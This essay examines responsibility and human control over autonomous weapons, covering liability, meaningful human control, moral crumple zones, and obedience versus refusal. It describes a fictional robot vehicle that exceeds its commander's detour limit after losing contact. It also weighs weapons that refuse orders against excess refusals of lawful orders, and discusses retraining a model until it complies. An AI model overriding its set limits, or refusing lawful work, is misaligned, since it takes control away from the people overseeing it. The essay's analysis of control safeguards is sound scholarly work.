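Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar. He thinks the comparison fails for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the commander would then be answering for the machine's decision. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects Sparrow's argument and finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. The artillery comparison holds at least for a munition with a frozen classifier, because the munition has no reasons of its own and its error rate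 can be measured before launch.

The comparison is weaker if the weapon keeps learning in the field or is used in conditions the tests did not cover, because the measured error rate may no longer apply. Even then, it would be fair to blame a commander for using a weapon whose behaviour nobody had measured.

A careful commander can have good test results, use the weapon in the right conditions and still kill a family. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for this, but the same can happen with artillery. Sparrow accepts that there will be accidents in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible.

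### Liability, states and signatures

Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so liability does not always depend on finding someone at fault. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks people who work on ethics and policy probably underestimate how far rules such as product liability already reach. A 2024 EU directive explicitly classifies software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The maker of the galloping robot could not escape liability just by pointing out that the robot had learned to gallop on its own.

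Product liability can pay for a child's treatment, but it does not establish that anyone did wrong. It is also much less useful in war, because many countries' courts protect governments and their weapons suppliers from most claims about combat.

States can be responsible even when no individual is. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that international law treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, as the conduct of the state. This applies whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Responsibility is harder to establish when a state works through an outside group, because the state is then responsible only if it had effective control over the operation.

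So there is no responsibility gap at the level of states, but enforcement is a serious problem. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states. One of them, the NotPetya attack of 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Victims of the eleven operations received almost no compensation.

The paper proposes a treaty clause that would make states responsible for harm done by autonomous cyber weapons, unless the state showed that the weapon had met a required standard of human control and had acted outside its programmed limits. This exception is a mistake. Under existing law, a state is responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders while acting as soldiers, and the same rule should apply to autonomous weapons.

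Another solution is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility and suggest that a person of high enough standing could take it on. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility.

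These proposals are better at establishing accountability than blame. A minister who signs for a weapon can be made to explain what it did and can lose office over it, even if the minister did nothing wrong. Victims' relatives would then have someone to question. But the signature would be a formality unless the minister could see the weapon's test results and block its use.

### Meaningful human control

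If responsibility depends on control, designers need to know what kind of control is enough. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account, which sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

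Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the weapon's behaviour must change when children are present. Getting the right answer in ordinary cases is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on pictures like those it had learned from, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

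Designers can test this by showing the system pairs of scenes that differ only in one important fact, such as whether a child is beside the vehicle, and checking that its output changes. They can also vary something irrelevant, such as snow, and check that the output stays the same. Another option is to change the surroundings so that the system never has to draw a distinction it cannot make, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes, away from cyclists.

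Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commander's problem, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

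Designers can help by making a system's limits easy to check, but much of the work is training people and assigning duties. An armed force could show the responsible officer 50 recorded scenes and ask what the weapon would do in each. An officer who often guessed wrong would not be ready to formally accept responsibility for the weapon.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that, on their account, an indiscriminate weapon is under meaningful human control even when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it is doing what the commander wants. Their account lets us identify who is to blame, but a weapon that meets both conditions can still be used for a massacre.

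### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" is the wrong goal for armed forces because close supervision is slow, depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and removes much of the benefit of autonomy. They would rather treat machines somewhat like junior officers under "mission command", in which a commander sets the purpose and limits and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry out the mission. They cite an earlier proposal by Devitt for advance control directives, which specify what a system may do in various situations, much like the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

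They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves the decision.

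The vehicle probably made the right choice, since waiting could have killed the soldier. But an armed drone that treated its limits as flexible whenever it lost contact would be alarming. Orders to machines should therefore distinguish limits the machine may exceed, such as a journey time, from those it may not, such as the area in which a weapon may fire.

Hepworth and colleagues also claim that a chain of responsibility always exists because people decide to deploy these systems. Such a chain shows who was involved, but not whether any of them knew enough to deserve blame. Mission command also relies on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues themselves consider inapplicable to machines. A human subordinate who exceeds an order can be questioned and punished.

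### Putting a number on control

Nayak and colleagues try to measure human control with a score. They rate a system from 0 to 1 on how well its users understand it (U), can predict its actions (P), can override it (O), have time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The total is

0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 if that chance is 85 per cent and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian. The formula for the pass mark also assumes that military advantage must be at least 15 times the harm, a minimum that no court has adopted.

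The paper openly describes the weights as illustrative. Nobody has derived them from data or a survey of experts, and they can determine the result. Take an invented system that scores 1 on everything except override, where it gets 0.60 because an enemy might jam its abort link. With an 85 per cent chance of a civilian target, the results are:

| Weight on override | System's score | Pass mark | Result |
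|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 | Pass |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.875 | Pass |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.89 | Fail |

Whether a system passes can also depend on who rates it. Nayak and colleagues gave a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system 0.91, which was enough to pass at the lower mark. Three copies of a language model, rating it independently, gave it 0.80 to 0.82, so it failed.

The finding about real operations is more robust. All eleven fell below the required level on all five measures, so they would fail under any weighting. This suggests that a better rule would set a minimum for each measure, as the paper also recommends, so that excellent records cannot make up for an unreliable abort link.

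### The moral crumple zone

People usually find someone to blame after an accident, but it may be the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone by taking the blame for a technology they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

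One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the crew's confusion, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model.

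The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given the two junior pilots little practice at flying by hand. The certification rules treated the autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the crew enough time to take over. Because no certificate covered how well people and software worked together, only the crew could officially be found to have failed.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

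Operators do not always take the blame. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the software by the time the story became widely known.

Some solutions to the responsibility gap could create new crumple zones. The easiest way to ensure that someone is responsible is to put a junior officer's name on every strike. Insiders alleged that officers using the Lavender system had 20 seconds for each name on a list. An officer in that position would take the blame for a process that other people had designed. A fairer rule would hold operators responsible only for errors they had the time, information and authority to correct, and hold the person who set the 20-second pace responsible for the rest.

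### What obedience removes

A system that always accepts correction from its operators will also carry out their criminal orders. Human subordinates are less obedient, which is sometimes good. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a superior's order is no defence to a war crime if the order was manifestly unlawful. Soldiers therefore have both a legal and a moral reason to refuse such orders.

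East Germany provides an early example of using machines to replace people who might refuse to shoot. From the early 1970s, it fitted parts of its border fence with devices that fired metal fragments when someone disturbed a wire, whereas a guard could deliberately miss or look away. After reunification, German courts convicted both guards who had shot people and several of the leaders responsible for the border regime.

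Officials can refuse too. In March 2004 James Comey, then acting US attorney general, would not certify that a secret surveillance programme was lawful. The White House renewed it without him, but President George W. Bush agreed to changes after learning that Comey and other senior officials were ready to resign.

Automation weakens this check even if the remaining staff are just as conscientious. Suppose an unlawful surveillance operation needs 300 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses or reports it is 95 per cent. If software reduces the staff to three, the chance is 3 per cent.

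### Obedience or refusal

The best argument for obedience is that voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but neither can easily hold a model to account. If a supplier trains a weapon to refuse certain orders, a private company is deciding part of a country's defence policy. The model may also lack the information to tell whether an order is lawful. An order to bomb a school could be a crime, or the school might have closed months ago and now hold rocket launchers. An enemy who learned what made the weapon refuse could also fake those conditions, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks.

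A system that obeys "lawful authority" is hard to build. Software can check that an order carries a valid key, but this shows only that the sender has the key. After a coup, the plotters might have it. If two people claimed to be president, the system would obey whichever one controlled the key.

Building a system to refuse unlawful orders would give some protection against this, but it would also refuse some lawful ones. If one order in 10,000 is clearly unlawful, and a model refuses 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of lawful orders, it will wrongly refuse about 110 lawful orders for each unlawful one it stops. Commanders would soon demand a way to override the refusals. Soldiers also judge orders individually, so some may refuse an unlawful order that others obey, whereas all copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake. A single software update could also remove the refusals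 from every copy.

Refusing an order is easiest to defend when the rule is simple and exceptions are rare. A weapon could check targets against a list of working hospitals and reject any match, leaving people to judge whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive. People would have to keep the list up to date, since a hospital can lose its legal protection if an enemy fights from it.

### Two keys, and refusal without resistance

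Requiring two people to authorise an action restores some of the protection that comes from needing many people to carry it out. The American armed forces already use a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Software can enforce such a rule by splitting a cryptographic key among officials. In a simplified example, the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. Three officials each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two can draw the line and follow it back to x = 0, where y is 7. One official alone cannot find the key, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any value of y. Real systems use much larger numbers, and some let officials approve an order jointly without assembling the key, so nobody can copy it.

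The choice of officials matters more than the mathematics. Two officers who depend on the same general for promotion may give little more protection than one. The second key could belong to a military lawyer outside the commander's unit for a strike, or to a judge for a mass search of citizens' records. Nayak and colleagues would require the legislature to approve the deployment of autonomous cyber weapons that may attack civilian targets.

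It should take two people to start an attack but only one to stop it. This rule gives each of them a veto, which a spy or an overcautious official could abuse. Getting two people to agree also takes time, so the rule would not suit a ship's defences against an incoming missile.

A system can also refuse without resisting, as Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude. In a weapon or a surveillance tool, this could work as follows:

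1. The system declines before the operation starts, and tells the operator which rule it is applying.
2. It sends a record of the order and the refusal to an inspector outside the chain of command.
3. It leaves its off switch and other controls working.
4. If the commander still wants to go ahead, a person must carry out the order by other means and answer for it.

If the system refuses an order, a determined commander can still use another weapon, but the order then goes to a person who can also refuse it and who knows that a court may one day examine it. The system must refuse early, because a drone that stops following orders while protecting a convoy could get people killed.

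The commander might instead order technicians to retrain the model until it complies. Changing the refusal rules should therefore also require two keys, one held by the inspector, and the weapon should run only a version of the model signed with both keys.
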